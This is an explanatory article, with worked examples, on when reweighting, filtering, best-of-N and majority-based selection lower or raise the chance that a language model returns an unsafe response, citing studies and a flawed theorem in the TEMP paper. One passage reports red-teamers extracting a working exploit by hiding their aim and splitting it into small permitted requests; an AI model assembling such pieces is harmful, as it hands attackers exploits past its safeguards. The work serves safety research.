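# Whether reweighted sampling can reduce the probability of unsafe model outputs

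## Sampling, candidate responses and what counts as unsafe

Reweighted sampling is a way of choosing among the responses a language model can give to a prompt. The system that runs the model makes some responses more likely and others less likely, then picks one at random using the new probabilities. Engineers often use it to get better answers. It could also serve as a safety measure, because many prompts have both harmless and harmful responses, and well-chosen weights should make the harmful ones less likely. Weights that favour the wrong responses increase the risk of a harmful output.

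### From token probabilities to whole responses

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Its toy example has only four words to choose from. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. To produce text, the software draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a special end marker. Real models choose from far more options, called tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

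The probability of a whole response follows by multiplication. Once "all" stands in the text, "the" has a probability of 77%, so the continuation "all the" has 0.44 × 0.77, or about 34%. For a prompt x and a response y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the rule is:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

For a given prompt, the base distribution is the set of probabilities with which the unmodified model produces each possible response. There are far too many possible responses to list, but anyone with access to the token probabilities can compute the probability of a particular response, even one that a different model wrote. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) base a safety method on this fact in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. Because any exact wording of a long answer has a tiny probability, the quantities that matter for safety are sums of probabilities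 over groups of responses.

In plain random sampling, every token has some chance of being drawn. Rare tokens are together probable enough that odd sentences turn up regularly, as the textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* explains. A common remedy is to lower the temperature, a number by which the software divides the model's raw scores before turning them into probabilities. In the four-word example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 44% to 59% and cuts that of "that" from 8% to 2%. At 0.1, "all" has a probability of 95%. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token. The base distribution therefore depends on the model, its settings and its prompt.

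### Why the same prompt can go either way

Safety training usually makes harmful responses improbable without eliminating them. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a joke that would make a grandfather laugh. The first few jokes may be harmless, but because each response is sampled at random, the same model can produce one that demeans a minority after enough attempts.

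Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often models respond differently to the same openly harmful request. Larsen gave 876 such requests to four small open models, running each request twenty times per model, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label. At temperature 1, changing only the seed produced mixed labels on 12% to 24% of prompts. Even at temperature zero, where the output should be fixed, 5% to 12% of prompts received mixed labels. Larsen attributes this variation at temperature zero to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the labelling model, so the overall rates somewhat overstate how often the models' behaviour changed.

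Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, collected 100 replies per prompt at each temperature and treated each reply as an independent trial with a fixed chance of failure. The failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. However, Larsen found the least compliance at temperature 1, possibly because the replies there were less coherent, so it is still unclear whether a lower temperature is safer.

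Rates of this kind are also averages over many prompts. A rate of 5.5% could mean that every prompt produces an unsafe response about one time in eighteen, or that a few prompts always do and the rest never do. Choosing among responses can help in the first case but not in the second, because the prompts that fail have no safe responses to choose from. The quantities below therefore refer to one prompt at a time.

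### A bank of ten responses

*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) discusses the question "How do I create a strong chemical reaction at home?" One answer recommends mixing ammonia with bleach, which gives off a toxic gas. Another warns against home chemistry and offers nothing else. A third suggests baking soda and vinegar. Suppose for simplicity that a model has exactly ten possible responses to this question, each with a base probability of 10%, and three of them recommend the toxic mixture.

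The ten responses are the candidate set, the fixed, finite collection from which the system returns one. In practice, a candidate set is often a handful of responses sampled from the model. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh add a standard refusal to these. The three dangerous responses form the unsafe set. The unsafe probability is the chance that the system returns a response from that set, here 30%. The odds are the unsafe probability divided by the safe probability, here 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43.

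The number of unsafe responses is a poor guide to the probability of an unsafe output. If three of a model's ten possible responses were unsafe and each had a base probability of 2%, the model would give an unsafe response 6% of the time. A system that picked one of the ten with equal chances would raise that to 30%. "Choosing at random" can mean sampling by the base probabilities or picking with equal chances, and the two are equivalent only when the base probabilities are equal.

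A weight is a non-negative number that multiplies a response's base probability, after which the system rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. With w(y) for the weight of response y, the new probability is

q(y) = w(y) p(y) / Σ w(z) p(z),

where the sum runs over every response z in the candidate set. The table shows what happens to the equal-probability bank when the dangerous responses get half the weight of the others.

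| Responses | Content | Base probability of each | Weight | New probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Experiment with baking soda and vinegar | 10% | 1 | 11.8% |
| 5–6 | Advice to work in a supervised laboratory | 10% | 1 | 11.8% |
| 7 | Refusal in the model's own words | 10% | 1 | 11.8% |
| 8–10 | Recipe that produces toxic gas | 10% | ½ | 5.9% |

Halving the weight of every unsafe response reduces the unsafe probability from 30% to 17.6%. The weighted probability is 15%, but rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to 1 raises it to 17.6%. The odds of an unsafe response halve exactly, from 3:7 to 1.5:7, so odds are easier to use when working with weights. A response with a weight of zero is never sampled.

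The unsafe set consists of the responses that are unsafe under the true criterion, whether or not anyone can identify them. Kalai and colleagues prove their results for every possible unsafe set, so their method doesn't need a list of unsafe responses. They have in mind cases such as an ordinary-looking picture in which a model has hidden a credit card number.

Measurements have to use a stand-in for the true criterion, and the choice can change the result substantially. In Larsen's data, one request for harmful instructions drew three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones. The probability of an unsafe response is 40% if only full answers count as unsafe and 85% if partial ones count too. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026), Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative. In one flagged case, the model declined to name an injection dose the user had requested,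 then explained how to make an injection safer. Readers would disagree about whether that reply was unsafe or sound harm reduction.

### Reweighting, retraining and refusing

Reweighting changes how often the system returns each of the ten responses, but not the responses themselves. People easily confuse it with refusing to answer or changing the model, which affect the bank of responses differently.

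Suppose a filter flags responses 8 and 9 but misses response 10. If the system gives the flagged responses a weight of zero, eight equally likely responses remain. One of them is dangerous, so the unsafe probability is 12.5%. Redrawing until the filter passes a response has the same effect. If the system instead draws once and returns a fixed refusal when the filter flags the response, the unsafe probability is 10%. This is lower than with reweighting because the probability of responses 8 and 9 goes to the refusal, so response 10 doesn't become more likely. However, one request in five gets no answer.

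A system abstains when it returns no response, or a fixed refusal, in place of a candidate. Davidov and colleagues mention refusing and drawing again as standard ways to use a filter to protect users. Kalai and colleagues count abstention as safe, and they note that a system that always abstains has no risk but is useless. The probability of an unsafe output therefore means little unless the abstention rate is reported with it.

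Response 7 is also a refusal, but the model wrote it. It has a base probability like any other candidate, and a rule can give it more or less weight.

Some systems hand a blocked request to a second model. The Interconnects newsletter post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's description of such an arrangement for Claude Fable 5. When classifiers (separate AI systems that detect possible misuse) flag a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, so the response is sampled from a different base distribution.

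Retraining changes the base distribution. In the bank, it might cut responses 8 to 10 from 10% each to 1% each, make the refusal more common, or introduce an eleventh response that was previously too improbable to appear. OpenAI reports in an account of the path to its model Astra (2026) that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The model itself produces these refusals, and OpenAI runs separate classifiers on top. According to OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the model handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. A filter that can only block responses could not have achieved both, because it can add refusals but not remove them.

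Changing the prompt can shift the base distribution without any training. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.67% of harmful requests without a system prompt and to 99.53% with the one used on claude.ai.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh argue for selection because retraining takes labelled data, computing power and expert supervision, and developers have to repeat it when the safety requirements change. They also point out that a small company that rents a model through an online interface usually cannot retrain it, but can still choose among its outputs. However, selection can never return a response that is missing from the candidate set.

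### Where the choice takes place

The most visible use of reweighting is to pick the response that a user sees. *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on a Google dialogue model of that name, describes an early version in which the model generates several possible responses, discards those it classifies as unsafe, and ranks the rest by quality. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh observe that much current practice also involves choosing from a finite set of candidates. In best-of-N sampling, a system draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. An AI agent picks its next action from a short list, and a system that answers from retrieved documents chooses from a finite pool.

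Selection also happens earlier, when developers choose the responses to train a model on. Jurafsky and Martin describe preference training, in which people or another model compare two responses to one prompt and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected. For a request about how to embezzle money, the chosen response declines because embezzlement is a felony, and the rejected one suggests starting with fake expense reports. Training then makes responses like the chosen one more probable. Because the model learns from the selected responses, a poor selection rule does lasting damage. *Healing Unsafe Dialogue Responses with Weak Supervision Signals* (2023) studies this setting, using responses sampled from a dialogue corpus as training labels.

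In either place, the weight can be the same for every response. *Healing Unsafe Dialogue Responses with Weak Supervision Signals* proves that random sampling leaves the unsafe share of the labels equal to that of the corpus. The weight can also favour responses that the model produces often, or it can depend on a score, such as a classifier's safety score or a helpfulness rating, or on the probabilities that other models assign to the same response.

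### Harms that no single response contains

An unsafe set divides responses into two classes, and Kalai and colleagues note that their results also hold if each response has a degree of harm instead. Both approaches judge one response at a time, which they say leaves out societal harms and harms that arise from several interactions. For example, a model can treat two groups of people differently on average even though each of its replies is acceptable when read alone. A separate problem is that a small unsafe probability adds up over many draws, even when the unsafe set is complete.

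The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that testers from Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired to attack the model, could not get it to produce a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) on its own. In ten sessions, they hid their overall aim from the model and split the task into small defensive or educational requests, each allowed by Anthropic's policy. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, with a weaker second model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, so the added danger may have been slight. Even so, a rule that judged each reply separately would have down-weighted little in these sessions.

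Long conversations raise a similar difficulty. In Anthropic's tests without standing instructions, 99.3% of Fable 5.1's single replies to requests related to suicide and self-harm were harmless, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of whole conversations. The two tests use different prompts and grading rules, so the gap does not measure only how risk accumulates over a conversation. One could treat a whole conversation as a single response and define the unsafe set over conversations, but a system that answers a live user has to choose each reply before it knows what the user will write next.

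## The exact condition under which reweighting lowers risk

Reweighting makes a harmful reply to a prompt less likely exactly when the mean weight of the unsafe responses is lower than that of the safe ones. The risk rises if the unsafe responses have the higher mean and stays the same if the means are equal. The proof is short and leads to firm limits on what a selection rule can achieve.

### Comparing two mean weights

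Let p, written without a response, stand for the base unsafe probability, which is the sum of p(y) over all unsafe responses. Assume that it lies strictly between 0 and 1. Let u be the mean weight of the unsafe responses and s the mean weight of the safe ones, with s above zero. Both means use the base probabilities, so a response that the model produces twice as often counts twice as much:

u = Σ w(y) p(y) / p, summing over the unsafe responses

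s = Σ w(y) p(y) / (1 − p), summing over the safe responses

Before rescaling, the unsafe responses have a total of p × u and the safe ones a total of (1 − p) × s. Rescaling divides both totals by the same number, which cancels in the odds:

new odds = (p × u) / ((1 − p) × s) = old odds × u / s

In the bank of ten responses, halving the weight of the three dangerous recipes gave u = ½ and s = 1, which is why the odds halved.

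Because only the means matter, a rule can eliminate most of the unsafe responses without lowering the risk. Suppose responses 8 and 9 get a weight of 0, response 10 gets a weight of 3, and every safe response gets a weight of 1. The mean unsafe weight is (0 + 0 + 3) / 3 = 1, the same as the safe mean, so the risk stays at 30%. The system no longer returns two of the three recipes for toxic gas, but it returns the third three times as often.

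A rule can also backfire by penalising safe responses. Suppose a scorer that rewards practical detail gives a weight of ½ to each of the four baking-soda experiments and three dangerous recipes, ¼ to each of the two responses that recommend a supervised laboratory, and 0 to the refusal. Each dangerous recipe loses half its weight, and none has more weight than a baking-soda experiment, but the risk still rises from 30% to 37.5% because the safe responses lose more weight on average. Their mean weight is 2.5 / 7, or about 0.36, compared with 0.5 for the unsafe responses.

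The identity also explains why picking with equal chances can be dangerous. In the earlier example, three of the ten responses were unsafe, each with a base probability of 2%, and equal chances raised the risk from 6% to 30%. Equal chances amount to weighting each response by 1 / p(y). The mean weight is then 3 / 0.06 = 50 for the unsafe responses and 7 / 0.94, or about 7.4, for the safe ones. The odds of an unsafe response rise by the ratio of these means, about 6.7, from 6:94 to 3:7.

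The same ratio has very different effects on different prompts. Halving the odds lowers a 1% risk to 0.5%, but a 99% risk only to 98%.

### The same condition as a covariance

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. It is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. Let I(y) be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, so that the mean of I under the base distribution is p. The new unsafe probability is the mean of w × I divided by the mean of w. Subtracting p gives

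new unsafe probability − p = Cov(w, I) / mean of w

The risk falls exactly when the covariance between weight and harm is negative, meaning that harmful outputs have a lower average weight than harmless ones. For the halving rule, the mean of w × I is 0.15, the mean weight is 0.85 and p is 0.3, so the covariance is 0.15 − 0.85 × 0.3 = −0.105. Dividing by the mean weight gives a drop of 12.4 percentage points, from 30% to 17.6%. Biologists use the same relation to describe natural selection, with the number of offspring as the weight. A trait spreads if the animals that carry it tend to have more young.

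The covariance form is useful because it limits how far any rule can move the risk. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, use it to study systems that filter responses for safety and then rank the rest, but the argument works for any starting distribution. A covariance is never larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations. If the weights have a mean of 1, the risk can therefore change by at most

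(standard deviation of the weights) × √(p(1 − p))

A rule whose weights hardly vary cannot raise or lower the risk much. For the halving rule, the scaled weights have a standard deviation of 0.27. Multiplying this by √(0.3 × 0.7), or 0.46, gives a maximum change of 12.4 points. The rule reaches this limit because its weights differ only between safe and unsafe responses. The scorer that rewards practical detail has more variable weights, so its limit is higher, at 19 points in either direction. It changes the risk by only 7.5 points because much of the variation is among the safe responses.

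### Why more draws do not help by themselves

The simplest way to choose from several draws is to pick one uniformly at random. Every draw then has the same weight, so u equals s and the risk stays at p, however many draws there are. *Healing Unsafe Dialogue Responses with Weak Supervision Signals* has the same result for training labels. With two draws from the bank, both are unsafe 9% of the time and exactly one is unsafe 42% of the time. A random pick returns the unsafe response from half of the mixed pairs, so the total risk is 9% + 21% = 30%, which equals p.

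The result doesn't require the draws to be independent, because each draw has a probability p of being unsafe and the system picks a position in the list regardless of the content there. Wachi and colleagues include this rule as a control in a simulation where 39% of draws are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the rest. Unsafe responses therefore make up 1/40, or 2.5%, of those that pass. When the system picked uniformly among them, the unsafe rate stayed near that level as the number of draws rose to 8,192.

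A larger pool changes the risk only if the rule's choice depends on what the responses contain. It is more likely to include a safe response, but also more likely to include a dangerous one. Ten draws from the bank contain at least one safe response more than 99.999% of the time and at least one dangerous recipe 97% of the time.

When reweighting lowers risk, extra draws can lower it further by letting the weights take fuller effect. Suppose the system draws N responses from the bank, gives each unsafe one half the weight of a safe one, and picks in proportion to the weights. With one draw there is no choice, and the risk is 30%. With two draws, the system returns the unsafe member of a mixed pair one time in three, so the risk is 9% + 14% = 23%. It falls to 21% with three draws and 18.5% with ten. As N grows, the risk approaches the 17.6% that the odds identity gives for the whole bank,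 and further draws barely reduce it.

Removing duplicates before picking one response at random with equal probability changes the result, because the system then chooses among distinct responses rather than draws. If a model has only ten possible responses, a large enough pool will contain all of them, so in the example with three rare unsafe responses, the risk would climb from 6% towards 30% as the pool grew. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so removing exact copies of them makes little difference.

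### Limits on weights that are never zero

Many rules keep their weights within a fixed range. Suppose that every weight lies between w_min, which is above zero, and w_max. The mean unsafe weight cannot be below w_min and the mean safe weight cannot be above w_max, so

new odds ≥ old odds × w_min / w_max

Reweighting can lower or raise the odds of an unsafe response by at most a factor of w_max / w_min. With weights between ½ and 1, no rule can bring the risk of the bank below 17.6%. Lowering it to 1% means cutting the odds from 3:7 to 1:99, which requires w_max / w_min to be at least 42. That minimum is enough only if every unsafe response gets the minimum weight and every safe one the maximum, so a rule that sometimes misclassifies responses needs a wider range.

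This limit applies to a common way of tuning language models. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that try to raise a response's score r, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The ideal solution weights the base probability of each response by e^(r/β). If scores run from 0 to 1, the weights run from 1 to e^(1/β). At β = 0.5 the odds can fall by a factor of 7.4 at most, which would take the bank from 30% to 5.5%. Reaching 1% requires β below about 0.27, but a weaker penalty also increases the effect of any errors in the score.

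Positive weights never remove the risk completely, because the total p × u is zero only if every unsafe response the model can produce has a weight of zero.

Retraining has a similar weakness, because standard training never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that must never use the word "bad". Developers could sample many texts, delete those that contain the word and train the model on the rest. The model would use the word less often, but any response that was possible before the training would remain possible, even if it may be extremely rare. Kim and colleagues therefore argue that a strict guarantee requires a check when the model is used.

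### The best and worst results from N draws

When the rule is to pick the response with the highest score, the effective weights become more extreme as the number of draws grows, so the limit for bounded weights doesn't apply. The rule is still limited in another way, because it can return only responses the model has drawn.

Suppose a system makes N independent draws for one prompt and must return one of them unchanged. With probability p^N, every draw is unsafe, and every possible rule returns an unsafe response. With probability (1 − p)^N, every draw is safe, and every possible rule returns a safe one. Whatever the rule, the unsafe probability therefore satisfies

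p^N ≤ unsafe probability ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N

Both ends of the range are attainable. A rule that always returns a safe response when at least one of the N responses is safe has a risk of exactly p^N. A rule that always returns an unsafe response when at least one is unsafe has a risk of exactly 1 − (1 − p)^N. Choosing between these two rules with a biased coin can give any risk in between. The proof makes no assumption about how the rule chooses, so it covers voting, ranking and judging by another model as well as reweighting.

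The table compares these limits with two of the rules above, using the bank of ten responses.

| Number of draws | Lowest possible risk | Dangerous responses get half weight | Equal pick | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 23% | 30% | 51% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 21% | 30% | 65.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 18.5% | 30% | 97.2% |

Best-of-N can lower or raise the risk, depending on the score. Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability that it returns a particular response when no two responses have the same score. It is the total base probability of all responses that score no higher than this one, raised to the power N, minus the total for those that score strictly lower, also raised to the power N. With two draws from the bank, the top-scoring response has a probability of 1² − 0.9² = 19%, and the lowest-scoring one has 0.1² = 1%. The three dangerous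 recipes have a combined base probability of 30%. This falls to 0.3² = 9% if they have the lowest scores and rises to 1 − 0.7² = 51% if they have the highest.

The upper end matters most when unsafe responses are rare. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with only two possible responses, where the unsafe one has a small base probability ε but a higher score. Best-of-N returns the unsafe response whenever it appears among the N draws, so the risk is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. If ε is 1%, the risk is 1% with one draw, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500. The choice of rule matters more as the number of draws increases.

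These limits apply to one prompt at a time. Using an average failure rate over many prompts as p can make the lower limit far too low. The limits also assume that the draws are independent. If all the draws were copies of one response, reweighting could not change the risk, so both limits would equal p.

A system that can abstain can go below the lower limit because it doesn't have to return one of its draws. If it recognises every unsafe response and returns nothing when all N draws are unsafe, its risk is zero. With two draws from the bank, it would leave 9% of requests unanswered. Adding a standard refusal to the candidates, as Nguyen and Tran-Thanh do, has the same effect because the refusal is always available.

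### How much the model has to change

Removing the unsafe responses also changes how often the safe ones appear. A common measure of the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a new distribution q and the base distribution p(y), it is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Beirami and colleagues explain that developers want a small divergence because it suggests that the new system keeps most of the original model's abilities.

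The obvious way to remove the risk is to give unsafe responses a weight of 0 and safe ones a weight of 1. The result is the base distribution conditional on the response being safe. In the bank, each of the seven safe responses rises from 10% to 14.3%. In general, every safe response becomes more likely by the same factor, 1 / (1 − p). The logarithm in the formula is then the same for every response, and the divergence is

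D = −log(1 − p)

No other zero-risk distribution is closer to the base distribution. To see why, call the safe-only distribution g and let r be any other distribution that never returns an unsafe response. Since g(y) = p(y) / (1 − p) for every safe response, the divergence of r splits into two parts:

D(r‖p) = D(r‖g) − log(1 − p)

The term D(r‖g) is positive unless r and g are the same, so every alternative to g has a larger divergence. Kim and colleagues take g as the ideal distribution for any strict requirement on a model's output. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a paper on storing uncertain readings of scanned text, includes a short proof of the same result, which is not specific to AI safety.

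A method that blocks words during generation can also remove the risk, but it usually changes the model more. Suppose the four baking-soda experiments and the three dangerous recipes all begin with "Mix", while the other three responses begin differently. If the software blocks the word "ammonia" after "Mix", the baking-soda experiments receive the entire 70% probability of starting with "Mix", so each rises to 17.5%, while the two laboratory responses and the refusal stay at 10% each. The divergence is 0.39 nats, compared with 0.36 for the safe-only distribution. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) notes that conditioning is the only method that keeps the relative probabilities of all acceptable outputs.

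Redrawing until a response is safe produces the safe-only distribution exactly. Building that distribution into the model is harder, because Kim and colleagues prove that, for some models and some easily checked requirements, no efficient model that writes one token at a time can reproduce the distribution of responses that meet the requirement. Their proof assumes, as is standard, that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly.

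Redrawing takes 1 / (1 − p) attempts on average, and the divergence is the logarithm of this number. The number of extra attempts and the divergence are both tiny when the problem is rare and grow large as it becomes common.

| Base unsafe probability | Divergence after removing all unsafe responses | Average draws per safe response |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 nats | 1.01 |
| 30% (the bank) | 0.36 nats | 1.43 |
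| 50% | 0.69 nats | 2 |
| 99% | 4.6 nats | 100 |

The 50% row matches an example in Beirami and colleagues' work on best-of-N. A model has two equally likely outputs, and the good one scores higher, so best-of-N returns the bad one with probability 1/2^N. As N grows, the divergence approaches log 2, about 0.69 nats, and never exceeds it, because extra draws barely change the distribution once almost all the bad outputs are gone. Many earlier papers had calculated the divergence of best-of-N as log N − (N − 1)/N, which grows without limit. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound.

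Removing a small risk therefore changes the distribution very little, if the system can identify the unsafe responses. At p = 1%, the safe responses become only about 1% more likely than before, and the system rarely has to redraw. The divergence depends on how much probability the system removes, whether or not the removed responses are unsafe. Deleting 1% of the probability at random would also produce a divergence of 0.01 nats, but the risk would stay at about 1%.

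## Weights based on how common a response is

A system can give more weight to the most common kinds of response, which requires no safety classifier or human labels. This lowers the risk of an unsafe output if safe responses resemble one another more than unsafe ones do. Researchers have proposed the same approach for cleaning training data. Lowering a model's temperature works in much the same way, and both methods can also raise the risk.

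### Why the common response might be the safe one

The argument assumes that few responses to a prompt are unsafe, that the unsafe ones differ from one another and so form many small groups, and that the safe ones are similar and so form a few large groups. If all three assumptions hold, a rule that favours large groups also favours safe responses, even though it doesn't identify which responses are safe.

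For most prompts, fewer than half of a safety-trained model's responses are unsafe, though some prompts can be exceptions. Larsen's four models refused between 78.5% and 92.5% of the time on average.

The evidence that safe responses are alike comes mainly from refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen2.5-7B at temperature zero on 100 harmful requests. The model refused 91 of them, and 87 of the refusals began with the same words, "I'm sorry, but I". *Safety Instincts* (2025) measured how uncertain four models were about each next token during 1,000 attempts to trick them into harmful answers. All four were less uncertain when they refused than when they complied. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) reports that refusals tend to end in stock phrases, while harmful answers end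 in many different ways.

Helpful answers don't always cluster like this. In the bank of ten responses about home chemistry, the baking-soda experiments make up 40% of the probability, the recipes for toxic gas 30%, the advice to use a supervised laboratory 20% and the refusal 10%. Suppose a system draws two responses, returns one of them if both belong to the same group, and otherwise draws a new pair. The probability that it returns a response from a given group is then proportional to the square of that group's share. The squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, so the unsafe probability is 0.09 / 0.30, which is still 30%. Always picking from the largest group, the baking-soda experiments, would lower it to zero.

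The result also depends on how finely the software divides the responses into groups. If it put two of the baking-soda experiments in one group and two in another, the toxic recipes would become the largest group. Squaring would raise the risk to 41%, and picking from the largest group would raise it to 100%, even though the responses and their probabilities had not changed.

### Sampling replacements for a training corpus

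*Healing Unsafe Dialogue Responses with Weak Supervision Signals*, a 2023 paper by Zi Liang and colleagues, gives the fullest version of the argument. Chatbots of that period learned from large collections of human conversations and picked up the insults in them. Developers could train a classifier to find offensive replies and replace them with a stock sentence, but this required many human labels and made the chatbots dull. Liang's team instead proposed TEMP, which replaces replies with more common ones from similar conversations.

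TEMP first groups replies by context. For casual conversation, it compares numerical representations of the preceding messages. For conversations about bookings, it groups replies that do the same job, such as giving a phone number and asking about price. Within each context, it then groups the replies by content. In the booking data, replies share a group only if they are identical after the software replaces details such as phone numbers with placeholders.

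For each reply in the corpus, TEMP then picks a group from the same context, favouring large ones, and takes a reply from it. One version always picks the largest group. Another uses softmax, which gives each group a probability proportional to exp(size / temperature). A small language model, T5-small, then learns to turn each original reply into its replacement. Some versions use several replacements per reply, or repeat the sampling during training so that the model does not memorise particular replacements.

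The softmax version also has an adjustment that is meant to favour the largest group strongly when it dominates and weakly when it does not. The printed formula does not do this, because it divides the gap between the two largest groups by that same gap, or by 0.001 if the gap is smaller than that. When sizes are measured in whole replies, the result is 1 whenever one group leads and 0 when the top two tie. The adjustment made a large difference in the experiments, so the software may have used another formula.

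### A majority is not enough

Liang and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The first is that random sampling leaves the unsafe share of the labels unchanged. The second covers rules that favour large groups. Let m be a group's share of the replies in one context, and let f(m) be the number a rule assigns to it before rescaling. According to the theorem, the unsafe share falls if f is convex (its graph curves upwards), there are at least as many safe groups as unsafe ones, and, when both lists are sorted by size, each unsafe group is smaller than the safe group at the same position.

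The theorem is false. Its proof wrongly concludes from the convexity of f that every safe group gains share and every unsafe group loses it. By the odds identity, whether reweighting makes unsafe outputs less likely depends on the mean weights of the safe and unsafe responses. The rule turns a share of m into one proportional to f(m), so a response in a group of share m has weight f(m)/m. A convex f can give responses in small groups the larger weights.

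Softmax does this when its temperature is high. For example, two safe groups with shares of 0.5 and 0.2 and two unsafe groups with shares of 0.15 each meet the majority assumption, and the exponential function is convex.

| Group | Original share | Weight at temperature 1 | New share at temperature 1 | Weight at temperature 0.1 | New share at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 3.3 | 31.7% | 297 | 90.1% |
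| Safe | 20% | 6.1 | 23.5% | 37 | 4.5% |
| Unsafe (each of two) | 15% | 7.7 | 22.4% | 30 | 2.7% |

With softmax weighting, the unsafe share rises from 30% to about 45% at temperature 1 but falls to about 5% at temperature 0.1. The softmax weight is e^(m/τ) / m, where m is the group's share of responses and τ is the temperature. The weight falls as m grows towards τ and rises afterwards, so softmax reliably gives more weight to the larger of two groups only if both shares are above the temperature. At very high temperatures, it picks every group with nearly equal probability, however small the group.

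The theorem concerns shares, but TEMP's printed softmax formula uses counts. With 100 replies in the example above, the weights at temperature 1 would be proportional to e^50, e^20 and e^15, so the largest group would be chosen almost every time.

Convexity does make f(m)/m increase with m if f is also zero at zero. Squaring has this property, because m² / m is just m. It still fails in the following case. One unsafe group has a share of 0.29, one safe group has 0.30, and forty-one safe groups have 0.01 each. The safe groups outnumber the unsafe one and the largest of them is bigger, so the majority assumption holds if the lists run from largest to smallest. (The paper does not give the order. The softmax example meets the assumption either way.)

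Squaring each group's probability gives the unsafe group a weight of 0.29² = 0.0841 and the safe groups a combined weight of 0.30² + 41 × 0.01² = 0.0941. The unsafe share rises from 29% to 0.0841 / 0.1782, or about 47%. The large safe group's share grows slightly more than the unsafe group's, but the small safe groups' combined share falls from 41% to about 2%. A prompt with one stock dangerous answer and many different good ones would have a distribution like this.

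Reweighting is guaranteed to lower the risk if every safe group is larger than every unsafe group and f(m)/m increases with m. Every safe response then has a higher weight than every unsafe one, so the mean weight of safe responses is also higher. The softmax example violates only the condition on f, and the squaring example violates only the condition on group sizes. Real responses will rarely meet the condition on sizes, since an unusual but harmless reply can form a smaller group than a common insult.

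Always picking from the largest group of responses removes the risk of an unsafe output if that group is entirely safe, whatever the sizes of the other groups. If the largest group is entirely unsafe, every response this method returns is unsafe.

### What happened in the experiments

Liang and colleagues tested TEMP on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about booking hotels, restaurants and trains. They inserted marked unsafe text into some of the replies, at a low rate in one version and a high rate in another. They then gave the trained systems ordinary user messages and counted how often the inserted text appeared in their output. The table shows the results for SOLOIST, a dialogue system built on the language model GPT-2.

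| Version of SOLOIST | Unsafe responses, high pollution | Unsafe responses, low pollution | Conversations with an unsafe response, low pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.03% | 0.122% | 0.90% |
| TEMP with softmax | 4.18% | 0.027% | 0.20% |
| TEMP with the largest group | 0.29% | 0.038% | 0.28% |
| TEMP with random sampling | 2.05% | 0.058% | 0.38% |

At high pollution, picking from the largest group cut the rate of unsafe responses by about 85%, while softmax doubled it. SOLOIST showed the same pattern. Across the five dialogue systems, softmax raised the unsafe rate in three and lowered it in two, while picking from the largest group lowered it in four and left the fifth unchanged. This method also had little effect on usefulness. SOLOIST completed 69.2% of its tasks with it and 69.4% without it.

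The paper attributes the softmax failures to high pollution, which may have broken the majority assumption. A softmax that is too flat would cause the same failures even where the assumption holds. Only identical replies share a group in this test, so polluted replies that differ slightly would form many small groups, and a flat softmax gives small groups too much weight. The variety of unsafe responses then makes them more likely, although it was supposed to make them easy to avoid.

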